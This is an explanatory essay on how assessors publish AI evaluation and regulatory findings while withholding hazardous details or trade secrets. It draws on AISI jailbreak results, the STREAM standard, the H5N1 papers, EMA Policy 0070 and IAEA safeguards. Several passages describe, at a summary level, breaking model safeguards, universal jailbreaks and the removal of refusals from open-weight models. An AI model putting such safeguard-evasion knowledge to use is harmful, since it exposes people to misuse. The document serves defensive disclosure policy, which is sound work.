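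## Withholding details that could help someone cause harm

A verdict or band can keep a developer's score confidential, but an assessor has to remove hazardous details from the text itself. The reasons for removing them differ from the reasons for protecting a trade secret, and so does who can waive the protection.

### Why the developer's permission isn't enough

A company owns its trade secrets, can agree to their publication, and bears most of the resulting loss. An assessor who publishes a working jailbreak might harm other people, who have not agreed to its publication even if the developer has.

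The assessor may also have written the most hazardous text. To test whether a model can help with dangerous laboratory work, someone has to write the questions and decide what a good answer contains. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades models' laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, on a 10-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component, so the grading guide has to reflect which components are essential. AISI also tested selected protocols in a real laboratory. Someone who gets instructions from a chatbot can't be sure they work, but publishing them with the laboratory result would remove that doubt.

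Trade secrets usually lose value with time. A rival gains little from learning about a training run after the model is on sale. It is harder to predict how long hazardous details will stay dangerous. A jailbreak may stop working the day the developer blocks it, while instructions for making a pathogen can remain useful for decades. Those instructions may even become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper and AI models get better at explaining the difficult steps.

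### What each part of a report gives away

An evaluation report contains several kinds of information, and an assessor can publish some of them without the others.

| Part of the report | What a malicious reader gains | What a scientific reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A reason to try, and perhaps the name of the best model to use | The main finding |
| Score | An idea of how often the model's help is correct | Comparisons with experts and other models, and a check on the conclusion |
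| Task description | Clues about which steps specialists consider difficult | A way to judge whether the test resembles the real danger |
| Method that worked | Instructions for getting the same performance | The ability to repeat the test, or to see whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Weakness found | A way past the safeguards until the developer fixes it | The chance to look for the same flaw in other systems |

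AISI's account of the 40-fold difference between two models' safeguards is a good example of reporting a result without describing the attacks behind it. AISI gives the time an expert needed to break each model (10 minutes and more than seven hours) and how often the attacks then succeeded (98% and 89%). It also says that the first attack used a publicly known weakness and the second was new. A government can learn from this how much protection had improved, although an attacker also gets a hint that old methods may still work somewhere.

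Scores can be useful to the public and still encourage attackers. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one kind of virology work, compared with people using only the internet. A health ministry can learn from this that a barrier is lower, but someone with bad intentions can also learn that a model is worth trying. To know how much lower the barrier is, the ministry also needs the internet group's success rate, which would be of almost no use to an attacker. If 20% of that group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with a model. If only 2% did, the rate with a model would be about 9%.

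AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. Three of them test laboratory troubleshooting from images. AISI identifies these only as Tasks A, B and C, with the field of biology, and reports that experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Readers can still see that a model first beat the experts on two of the tasks in 2025, but they cannot tell whether the tasks resemble the problems that would stop an attacker.

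Leaving out the method that worked makes test results harder to interpret. Testers use special prompts, tools and repeated attempts to find out what a model can do at its best, a process called elicitation. AISI raised one model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the instructions and tools it was given. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or weak testing, and readers who know nothing about the method can't tell which. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share, even where testing for those capabilities is in everyone's interest.

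### What STREAM asks reports to publish

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting only a stated minimum.

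Under the standard, developers should provide an example question and answer from each test, and may black out the dangerous parts. The sample that McCaslin and colleagues provide hides the pathogen, the trait in question and the steps of the answer, but shows the form the answer had to take, roughly how many words are missing, and that the question was of about average difficulty for the test. These details are enough for a reader to distinguish a quiz about facts from a test of detailed planning.

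A developer can omit a detail and still get credit when even a redacted version would reveal too much, provided it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. McCaslin and colleagues allow this, for example, for ways around a model's safeguards and for elicitation methods too sensitive to publish.

With this arrangement, readers know that something is missing and that an outsider has seen it. How much this reassures them depends on the wording. "We received the full method" confirms only delivery, whereas "we reviewed the full method and consider the testing thorough" is a judgment for which readers can hold the institute accountable. STREAM also measures only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could get full marks.

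In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the final standard did. Of the 23 criteria assessed, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong.

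Publishing example questions and elicitation methods can be hazardous, but a developer can usually say what would change its mind without helping anyone build a weapon. Several other omissions also had little to do with safety. For example, the Gemini report left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added them from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

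The o3 report shows how much a harmless detail, such as a test's answer format, can matter. On a virology test where the model had to choose one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's designers later required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

Readers therefore need to know why a detail is missing. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. The scientific loss is the same whether an assessor withholds a detail to protect the public or a company's business, but only protecting the public justifies withholding it after the company agrees to release it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another proposed reporting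 format, asks authors to explain how they balanced transparency against security, privacy and misuse. It also suggests publishing the digital fingerprint of a confidential test plan. A developer could do the same for its incident log.

### Nuclear tests that the public sees only in summary

Much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons is a government secret. In April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* reported that the company disclosed no findings from the pilot because of the nature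 of the work.

Anthropic and the agency later built a classifier to separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, a process described in Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tried it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and sent the results to the agency to check. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The companies and agencies involved in such work can evidently publish a safeguard's accuracy without revealing the secrets it protects.

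Anthropic's system cards devote much less space to nuclear risks than to biological ones. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, the section on nuclear and radiological risks fits on one page, while the biological results take up about ten. The Opus 5 card's table of contents lists sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier is needed. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her argument that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal them, so Anthropic's promise is "security theater". A model might still help by explaining or combining public information, but outsiders can't judge how much without the test results. The NNSA could narrow the disagreement without describing a weapon, by stating publicly how many models it has tested, whether it tested them without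 safeguards, and whether the results led to changes.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already argued publicly over whether to print conclusions without methods. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Until then, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

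The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of two H5N1 studies but omit the experimental details and mutation data that would let others repeat the work. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quotes the recommendations, which were not binding. The board also wanted the authors to add text about the research's purpose, public health benefits and laboratory precautions, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

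The board's chair, Paul Keim, says in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." The board also argued that the basic results were enough to alert the world to the threat. On this view, reported in Asia Research News' *Comment*, publishing the results without the methods would bring most of the benefit at the lowest risk.

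In February 2012 the researchers presented more data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The NSABB met again in March and received a classified security briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision. Both papers appeared later that year, and *Science* made its issue on H5N1 free to read, according to the blog emptywheel.

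The two sides disagreed partly about the facts. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research.

The majority also expected knowledge of specific mutations to help health authorities watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. They worried that other countries would see the US as withholding information they needed and would cooperate less. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so attention to these mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

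The board reversed its recommendation after judging revised papers with new information, so the first recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the clarifications that persuaded the majority were technical details, and a redacted paper that gave only conclusions might have left readers more alarmed than the evidence justified.

Both sides wanted a secure way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need for them. No workable system existed, and the board expected legal difficulties in creating one. It therefore had to choose between releasing the mutation data to everyone and withholding it from almost everyone, although the data was useful mainly to specialist laboratories. Government AI institutes could give AI assessors a better option by agreeing to receive and check the methods they withhold.

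### When harmless facts combine

When the NSABB approved Fouchier's paper, it warned against adding information that would let someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. Whether the paper was safe to publish could depend on what other information was available.

AI reports can combine in the same way. Suppose an assessor writes in one report that Model A is among the best at biology, in another that Model A's safeguards fail against a publicly known attack, and in a third that its developer released it in a certain week. An attacker would need all three reports to identify the model from its release date, see that its skill at biology makes it worth attacking, and know to start with publicly known methods.

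Checking every combination of facts quickly becomes impossible. A report with 20 separate facts contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and readers can also combine those facts with ones from other publications. An assessor can instead start from the harm, list what an attacker would need, and cross off whatever is already public. If textbooks cover four of five necessary steps, the fifth needs protection even if it looks like a routine laboratory tip. The assessor would have to keep the list confidential.

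Combining scattered facts is also getting easier. AISI estimates that AI agents may have shortened one kind of biological design work from weeks to days, mainly because they can find and combine information from several sources. An assessor that cleared a detail for publication in 2024 because it judged that few people could connect it with other facts may need to reconsider before repeating it.

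### When the conclusion is the hazard

Removing methods doesn't help if the conclusion itself is useful to an attacker. The main finding of the H5N1 papers, that an airborne virus was achievable, could have helped any hostile government, but the NSABB always wanted to publish it because health authorities needed the warning.

For AI, the most awkward conclusion to publish is which model has the weakest safeguards. AISI reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks work on some very recent systems, but doesn't name those systems. Withholding the names may protect the public less than it seems to. If an expert needs 10 minutes to find and apply a known attack, trying it on five leading models takes less than an hour. Naming the weakest model would therefore save that attacker little time, while customers and regulators, who don't test jailbreaks themselves, would learn a great deal. But a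 headline about the easiest model to misuse could attract people who would otherwise never have tried.

An assessor can ask how much effort the conclusion would save an attacker and how defenders could use it. A weakness that took months to discover is worth withholding until the developer has fixed it, but attackers are probably already exploiting one that anyone can find in an afternoon. For weaknesses between these extremes, the assessor could name the model only to the developer and regulators, or publish only whether the risk crosses a set threshold.

 

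Readers may take an omission as a sign of a bad result, so it is safer to decide in advance which parts of a report to withhold for a whole category of test, and to withhold them even when the result is reassuring. The same reasoning applies outside AI. For example, the OPCW, the international chemical weapons inspectorate, has publicly confirmed a chemical's identity without printing its name.

### Publishing after a fix

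Software researchers' standard approach to this problem is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, agrees on a publication date, and publishes the details once the company has fixed it. This protects users before the details become public, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. *Evaluation Cards* would make the process easier to follow because it calls for a timeline showing when the tests took place, who received the results at each stage, and when the public received them.

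The approach works best when one company controls every copy of the system, and it fails for open-weight models because no company does. AISI points out that developers can't patch jailbreaks in these models, and that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off additional monitoring. A developer can release a safer version, but the old one remains in circulation, so the method may never become safe to publish.

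It is also hard to decide when to publish a flaw that several developers share, because some take longer to fix it than others. Suppose five developers need 10, 20, 30, 60 and 200 days. If the assessor publishes after 90 days, the slowest developer's users are exposed for another 110 days. If the assessor waits for everyone, the slowest developer decides when the public finds out, and has less reason to hurry. The assessor could disclose only the flaw's existence after 90 days and the method of exploiting it after 200, but even the first announcement may help a skilled attacker find it.

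A fix may also block only the attack that the assessor reported. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so one fix is poor evidence that a system is secure. Attackers could use a published method to devise a variation. Before publishing, the assessor should test close variants of the attack as well as the original.

Some hazards, such as pathogens, cannot be patched, and a new vaccine or better surveillance may take years. If a model reveals a dangerous biological method, the developer can block the answer, but the method will still work for anyone who reads it in a report. The assessor can instead publish the conclusion and the date the developer strengthened its safeguards, and give the method only to people who need it to prepare a defence.

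## Redacting trade secrets from published medicine trial reports

Trade secrets are easier to handle than hazardous details in one respect, because the assessor can ask the company to show what it would lose by publication. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) routinely asks companies to do this. Companies that want to sell a new medicine throughout the European Union send the agency their clinical trial reports. Since October 2016, under Policy 0070, EMA has published such reports after the decision on the medicine, with trade secrets and patients' identities removed.

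### From the company's proposal to publication

The policy covers a company's overview and summaries of its trials, the full trial reports, and three appendices: the trial plan, a blank copy of the form used to record each patient's data, and the statistical methods. EMA publishes the reports even if a company withdraws its application, so a company can't hide a bad trial by pulling out, the way Helaba hid its stress-test data.

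EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018) sets out an 84-day timetable:

- Day 0: the company submits the reports with its proposed redactions highlighted but still readable. It adds a table justifying each commercial redaction and a report on how it anonymized the patients.
- Day 10: EMA finishes checking that the package is complete.
- Day 47: EMA sends its decision on each commercial redaction and its comments on the anonymization.
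- Day 54: the company accepts the decision in writing or disputes it.
- Day 74: the company submits the final version, with the agreed passages blacked out.
- Day 84: EMA publishes it.

The company must declare that, apart from the redactions, the reports are the same ones it submitted for scientific review. EMA allows one round of questions about the justifications, and the company normally has five to seven days to answer. If the company doesn't answer, EMA rejects the redaction. That default is sensible because the company gains nothing by stalling.

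In the published version, commercial redactions are black with red lettering and personal ones are blue with black lettering. The colors show readers which kind of information was removed, but not how the company justified removing it. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025) confirms that the agency does not publish its conclusions on the proposed redactions.

A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend publication of the disputed passages in the meantime. EMA then publishes a version with the company's redactions in place, and replaces it once the court has ruled on the request. This lets the public read most of the report during the dispute.

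### What counts as commercially confidential

Under the policy, information is commercially confidential if it is not already public and disclosing it "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. EMA starts by assuming that most of the clinical information in the reports does not qualify.

The company has to justify each proposed redaction in a table that gives the page and the exact words. Each justification must explain what is innovative about the information, which current development programme it relates to, and how disclosure would hurt the company. The company also confirms that it has searched public sources for the information. EMA suggests checking at least its own website, the company's website, trial registries, other regulators' websites and the scientific literature.

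The European Medicines Agency discourages companies from hiding whole pages or tables when only a few words or figures are sensitive. For a quantity such as 2.5 mL/kg, it will consider letting them hide the number but not the unit.

The agency has five standard grounds for rejecting a redaction. EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) gives the number of times it used each one in the policy's first year:

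| Ground for rejection | Meaning | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | EMA found the information in a public source | 172 |
| Common knowledge | It follows from textbooks, guidelines or standard practice | 61 |
| Public interest | Readers need it to understand the trial or the decision | 57 |
| Insufficient justification | The company did not show how disclosure would harm it | 216 |
| Irrelevant justification | The argument did not match the passage | 50 |

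The guidance gives examples of justifications that EMA considers insufficient. One is that the results have not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, which addresses only the first half of the definition. Another is that the company spent a lot of time and money on its analytical methods, but an expensive method can still be standard. A third is that readers might take the information out of context and be misled about the medicine's safety. That is a concern about reputation, which EMA addresses by publishing the context as well.

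Under the public-interest ground, EMA won't redact the facts an outside analyst needs most: what a trial set out to measure, how the company chose the number of patients, the statistical methods, the side effects, and the results of inspections during the trial. A similar list for AI evaluations might include the number of attempts a model had at each task and the reasons for excluding results.

### How many redactions EMA accepted

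In its first year of publishing trial reports, EMA released 3,279 documents from 54 applications, a total of 1,308,244 pages. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions across 28 of the applications, counting each piece of information once per document. EMA accepted 109 (24%) and rejected 345. The accepted redactions affected 134 pages, about 0.01% of the total.

The page count may understate what readers lose, since one hidden number can matter more than a thousand pages of routine tables. The kinds of information that EMA agreed to hide are better evidence of the loss. The largest groups were the exact composition of a product (39 cases), details of laboratory methods (24), future development plans (18) and contracts with suppliers (11). A rival could use most of these facts directly, but readers usually don't need them to judge whether a medicine works.

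Half of the rejected proposals concerned information that was already public, which suggests that many companies hadn't searched carefully. Other companies may have had a real secret but defended it badly, and some may have asked for more than they expected to get. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the companies' secrets weren't real.

EMA's checks made a difference. In 2015 EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry association, suggested that the agency review commercial redactions only when someone asked for the document. This would have saved work, but many of the 345 unjustified redactions would probably have stayed in place, because readers can't easily tell which redactions are worth challenging.

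### Anonymizing patients in the same documents

Trial reports describe individual patients, sometimes in enough detail for a relative or journalist to recognise them. Each patient's risk of re-identification is 1 divided by the number of patients who share the same quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and country.

Suppose eight patients in a trial are Belgian women aged 60 to 64. Someone who knows that a particular one of these women took part has a one-in-eight chance of picking out her record, a risk of 0.125. If the company replaces "Belgium" with "western Europe" and the group grows to 20, the risk falls to 0.05.

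EMA recommends a limit of 0.09 on the risk of identifying the patient who is easiest to identify. This amounts to k-anonymity with groups of at least 12, because a group of 11 gives a risk of 1/11, slightly above the limit. Companies may choose another limit if they justify it.

Companies can also alter details instead of removing them. EMA's *Guidance on the anonymisation of clinical reports for the purpose of publication* mentions shifting patients' dates. If a company moves all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, analysts can still see that a side effect began three days after the first dose.

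Few companies did this at first. In the policy's first year, 43 applications contained patient identifiers. Companies measured the risk numerically in only four of these, all with the 0.09 limit, and rated it in words, such as high or low, in another 34. They relied mainly on redaction in 41 applications and on transforming the data in only two.

Analysts probably lost much more from these redactions than from those protecting trade secrets. Trial reports often contain case narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual patients, typically those who died or had serious side effects. Companies removed the narratives completely in 27 of the 38 applications that had them. In 11 applications they redacted adverse reactions throughout the trial reports. A table may record that a patient's death was unrelated to the medicine, but an outside analyst needs the sequence of events to check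 that judgment.

EMA's division of responsibility may help explain this. The agency rules on each commercial redaction, but it comments on a company's anonymization without formally approving it. A company could face serious consequences for revealing a patient's identity, while removing too much mainly makes its work harder for outsiders to check.

EMA has since become stricter. Companies may not now remove whole narratives by default, and they must explain any exception in the anonymization report, which EMA publishes. EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) adds that risk assessment is now the preferred approach and that companies have new advice on transforming details to keep the data useful. Trials for rare diseases remain difficult to anonymize, because 40 patients can form at most three groups of 12.

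EMA said nobody reported identifying a patient in the first year. But one company submitted a document without locking the redactions, so readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA took the documents down within hours. The agency judged the risk to patients negligible. The same mistake could do more harm in a more sensitive document, so an assessor should try to recover the redacted text from the final file before publishing it.

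### The pause from 2018 and the restart

Under the original policy, EMA was supposed to publish reports within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine, but it lacked the staff to keep up. At the end of 2018 it stopped publishing almost entirely while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and the COVID-19 pandemic then prolonged the pause. It still published reports on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

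EMA started publishing clinical data again in September 2023, beginning with medicines containing new active substances. The new deadline for publication is 120 days after the opinion of EMA's scientific committee, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data*. According to Quigley's presentation for EMA, *Full relaunch clinical data publication*, the company has until 30 days after the opinion to propose redactions, and the review takes at most 84 more days.

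In May 2025 EMA extended publication to all new applications, new uses of existing medicines, and new forms or strengths. It left out generics and biosimilars, which are copies or near-copies of medicines already approved. The 2026 system is based on these rules. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 applications that year, about as many as in 2024.

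When publication restarted, ProductLife Group's *Getting ready EMA Policy 0070 clinical data publication relaunch* reported that EMA had no plan to request data on medicines authorised during the suspension. Researchers can still request those documents individually under the EU's access law. The policy's second phase, which would release data on individual patients, has no date. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* says it is unlikely to begin soon.

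### Two companies that sued EMA

Companies have also challenged EMA's approach in court. The best-known cases concern requests under the EU's access law, not Policy 0070, but the agency tries to redact documents the same way under both.

PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a trial report on Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both argued that EMA should have presumed the reports confidential as a whole. A competitor could otherwise use years of expensive work as a guide to getting its own product approved, possibly in a country with weaker protection for such data.

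The General Court ruled for EMA in February 2018, and the companies appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Its Advocate General, Gerard Hogan, sided with the companies and recommended a general presumption of confidentiality. In January 2020 the Court of Justice rejected that advice and dismissed both appeals. It held that an EU body may use such a presumption in suitable cases but doesn't have to. A company that objects to publication must identify the passages it wants withheld and explain specifically how releasing them would harm it. The risk has to be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.

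These rulings matter more than the 24% acceptance rate because they put the burden of proof on the company, even when it can afford good lawyers. If the court had accepted the presumption, EMA would have had to justify publishing a report at all, instead of asking the company to justify each redaction.

### Canada's narrower definition

Under Canadian regulations in force since March 2019, clinical information in an application for a new drug generally stops being confidential business information once Health Canada, the national regulator, has made its final decision. The two exceptions are information that the company did not use to support the proposed use of the drug, and tests and methods that only that company uses.

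EMA's definition requires a judgment about economic interests, whereas the Canadian exceptions depend mostly on the type of information. For example, future development plans could qualify under the first exception, but a company could not protect a trial's results by proving that a rival would profit from them. The Canadian approach gives both sides less to argue about, though it could leave an unusual but genuine secret unprotected.

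A lawsuit had shown the need for clearer rules. Health Canada had refused to give the researcher Peter Doshi trial data on several vaccines and flu drugs unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 the Federal Court found the refusal unreasonable. The agreement would have let Doshi read the evidence but prevented other researchers from checking his conclusions against it.

EMA and Health Canada now use the same form for reporting on anonymization. They are also testing a joint procedure in which one agency reviews the redactions and both publish the result. The procedure should save work and prevent readers from using one agency's version to recover passages the other redacted.

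### Rejection letters in the United States

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it explains its reasons to the company in a "complete response letter". Until recently, it generally did not publish these letters unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's own announcement.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and other FDA staff published a study in the *BMJ* that compared the agency's confidential letters to drug companies with the companies' press releases. They could read the letters but not publish them, so they reported pooled results without naming companies or drugs. They divided 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 into 687 statements about deficiencies and looked for each one in the company's press release.

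The press releases contained only 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. The FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies mentioned 19 of these requests. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but companies disclosed this in only one press release.

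Pooling worked well here because the finding was about the group. Sixty-one letters were enough to show that companies' announcements were poor substitutes for the FDA's reasons, and readers could learn little about any one letter. Someone could search old press releases for the one that mentioned the deaths, but that company had already disclosed them. The study was much less useful to an investor or patient, who could not tell which six announcements had left the deaths out.

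The FDA began to publish the letters themselves a decade later. In July 2025 it released about 200 for drugs it had since approved, citing the 2015 study as evidence that companies misrepresented its decisions. Many of these were already available in the approval files. The release of 89 letters in September 2025 was more important because it included letters about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn. The FDA also promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. It redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

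A letter gives only the regulator's reasons, while a European trial report contains much of the evidence behind them. But the letters cover failures that are still news, and each is short enough for a journalist to read.

### What researchers found in the Tamiflu reports

The strongest evidence that trial reports are worth publishing comes from Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic, with the UK alone spending £424 million. A 2006 review by the Cochrane network, which assesses medical evidence, concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that this conclusion relied on a pooled analysis of ten trials from the manufacturer, Roche, and that eight of them had never appeared in full in a journal.

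The Cochrane team, which included Doshi, spent more than four years seeking the full reports. EMA released some in 2011, and Roche supplied the rest in 2013. In the new review, Tom Jefferson and colleagues (2014) used the reports of 20 Tamiflu trials. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, did not significantly reduce hospital admissions, and caused nausea and vomiting.

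Full reports can help readers check claims such as the one about pneumonia. The drug seemed to reduce pneumonia, but investigators had often recorded cases without confirming them. The reduction was not significant in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The appendices that EMA now publishes include blank copies of such forms.

The reports did not settle the argument. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded by a grant from Roche, analysed data on individual patients and found fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest complications needing antibiotics among people with confirmed flu. Researchers disagree partly about whether to count everyone treated or only those who turned out to have flu. Outsiders need data on individual patients to examine that choice thoroughly, and Policy 0070 doesn't yet provide it.

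The Tamiflu case also predates the policy, so it shows that full reports can change a conclusion, but not that EMA's redacted versions are equally useful. EMA's 2017 survey of its website's users is only modest evidence on that point. Of the 100 respondents who had accessed the data, 75 found it useful, but about 62% of all respondents worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry and only 14% were academic or scientific researchers.

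### Did publication harm the companies?

Competitors read the reports. One respondent from a small company gave "competitor review" as a reason for using the website. The pharmaceutical industry also makes most of the requests under the access law. EMA received 732 such requests in 2025.

Financial loss to the original company is harder to establish. PTC and MSD had a strong incentive to demonstrate a specific loss, and the courts found their explanations inadequate. But the companies were predicting harm from documents that were still secret, and EMA's figures do not track what happened to companies after publication. A rival could save money by reading another company's report and avoiding a failed trial design, and leave no evidence that it had done so. EMA would count that as a benefit, since avoiding duplicate trials is one of the policy's aims.

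Medicines also have legal protections that limit the harm from disclosure. Patents stop rivals from copying the product, and EU law prevents rivals for years from relying on the original company's trial data to get a copy approved. EMA stamps each published page with a warning that nobody may use it to support an application. An AI developer usually has no comparable protection for a training method or the design of a safeguard, so a rival that reads about it may be able to copy it at once. This is a reason to let AI developers redact more about training methods and safeguard designs, but not about how they tested a model or what they found.

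### Why companies cooperate

EMA reports that every company complied with the policy in its first year, even those that had withdrawn their applications. The direct penalty for refusing is just a published notice of non-compliance. But a company can't sell its medicine throughout the EU without giving EMA the evidence, and once EMA has the reports, anyone in the EU can request them. Since refusing won't necessarily keep the reports secret, a company has reason to cooperate and argue for its redactions in an orderly way.

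In 2018 the US FDA began a voluntary pilot, inviting companies to let it publish parts of their trial reports for up to nine newly approved drugs. Only one company, Janssen, took part, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020.

An AI assessor could copy EMA's justification table, deadlines and grounds for rejection. EMA could reject three quarters of the proposed redactions without losing its evidence, because the companies needed its approval. But if an assessor relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, each redaction it rejects may make the next developer less willing to share. As with publishing names, the assessor can partly offset this risk by agreeing the rules with developers in advance, preferably with an independent person to settle disputes.

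Even when publication is compulsory, companies can avoid disclosing some information. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a senior Janssen official's advice that the safest way to protect a secret is to leave it out of the trial report. This does no harm if the secret is irrelevant to the trial, and it may prevent a dispute. It becomes dangerous when the assessor needs the information, so the rules have to specify what a report must contain as well as what a company may remove.

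## Public conclusions from secret inspections: the IAEA and the OPCW

Two international inspectorates keep nearly all of their evidence secret and publish little more than their conclusions, whereas the European Medicines Agency can black out a few details in a trial report and publish the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 member states obey the treaty banning chemical weapons. Both give member governments fuller reports that the public can't read, so they show how a restricted annex works in practice.

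### What nuclear inspectors collect

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets the IAEA check it. Many have also signed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for undeclared material.

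Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. The agency also ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. In an earlier year, about half of the samples were nuclear material and half were environmental, according to the American Nuclear Society. Environmental samples are often just wipes of a wall or a machine, but they can pick up traces of uranium that a country never declared.

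Much of the work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap. It easily could if the standard error is 1.5 kg. But if the standard error is 0.3 kg, the gap is more than six times as large, and the plant would need to explain it.

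Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals can show that nobody moved the material even when the measurements are too imprecise to prove it.

### What paragraph 5 lets the agency publish

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, dates from the early 1970s. Paragraph 5 obliges the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not publish what it learns from inspections or pass it to anyone, with two exceptions:

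- It can give specific information about a country to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, and to staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards work requires.
- It can publish summarised information about the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to do so and the countries directly concerned agree.

The duty to protect secrets predates the model agreement and appears in an IAEA document of 1965. Governments have also written it into their rules for industry. A nuclear company that asks the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, for special protection of sensitive information must identify the passage and give its reasons in full, much as a drug company must for the European Medicines Agency.

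Under the second exception, a country can veto publication of even a summary of its own nuclear material. But paragraph 5 restricts the information the IAEA obtains and doesn't mention the conclusions it draws, so the agency's main public document on safeguards consists mostly of conclusions.

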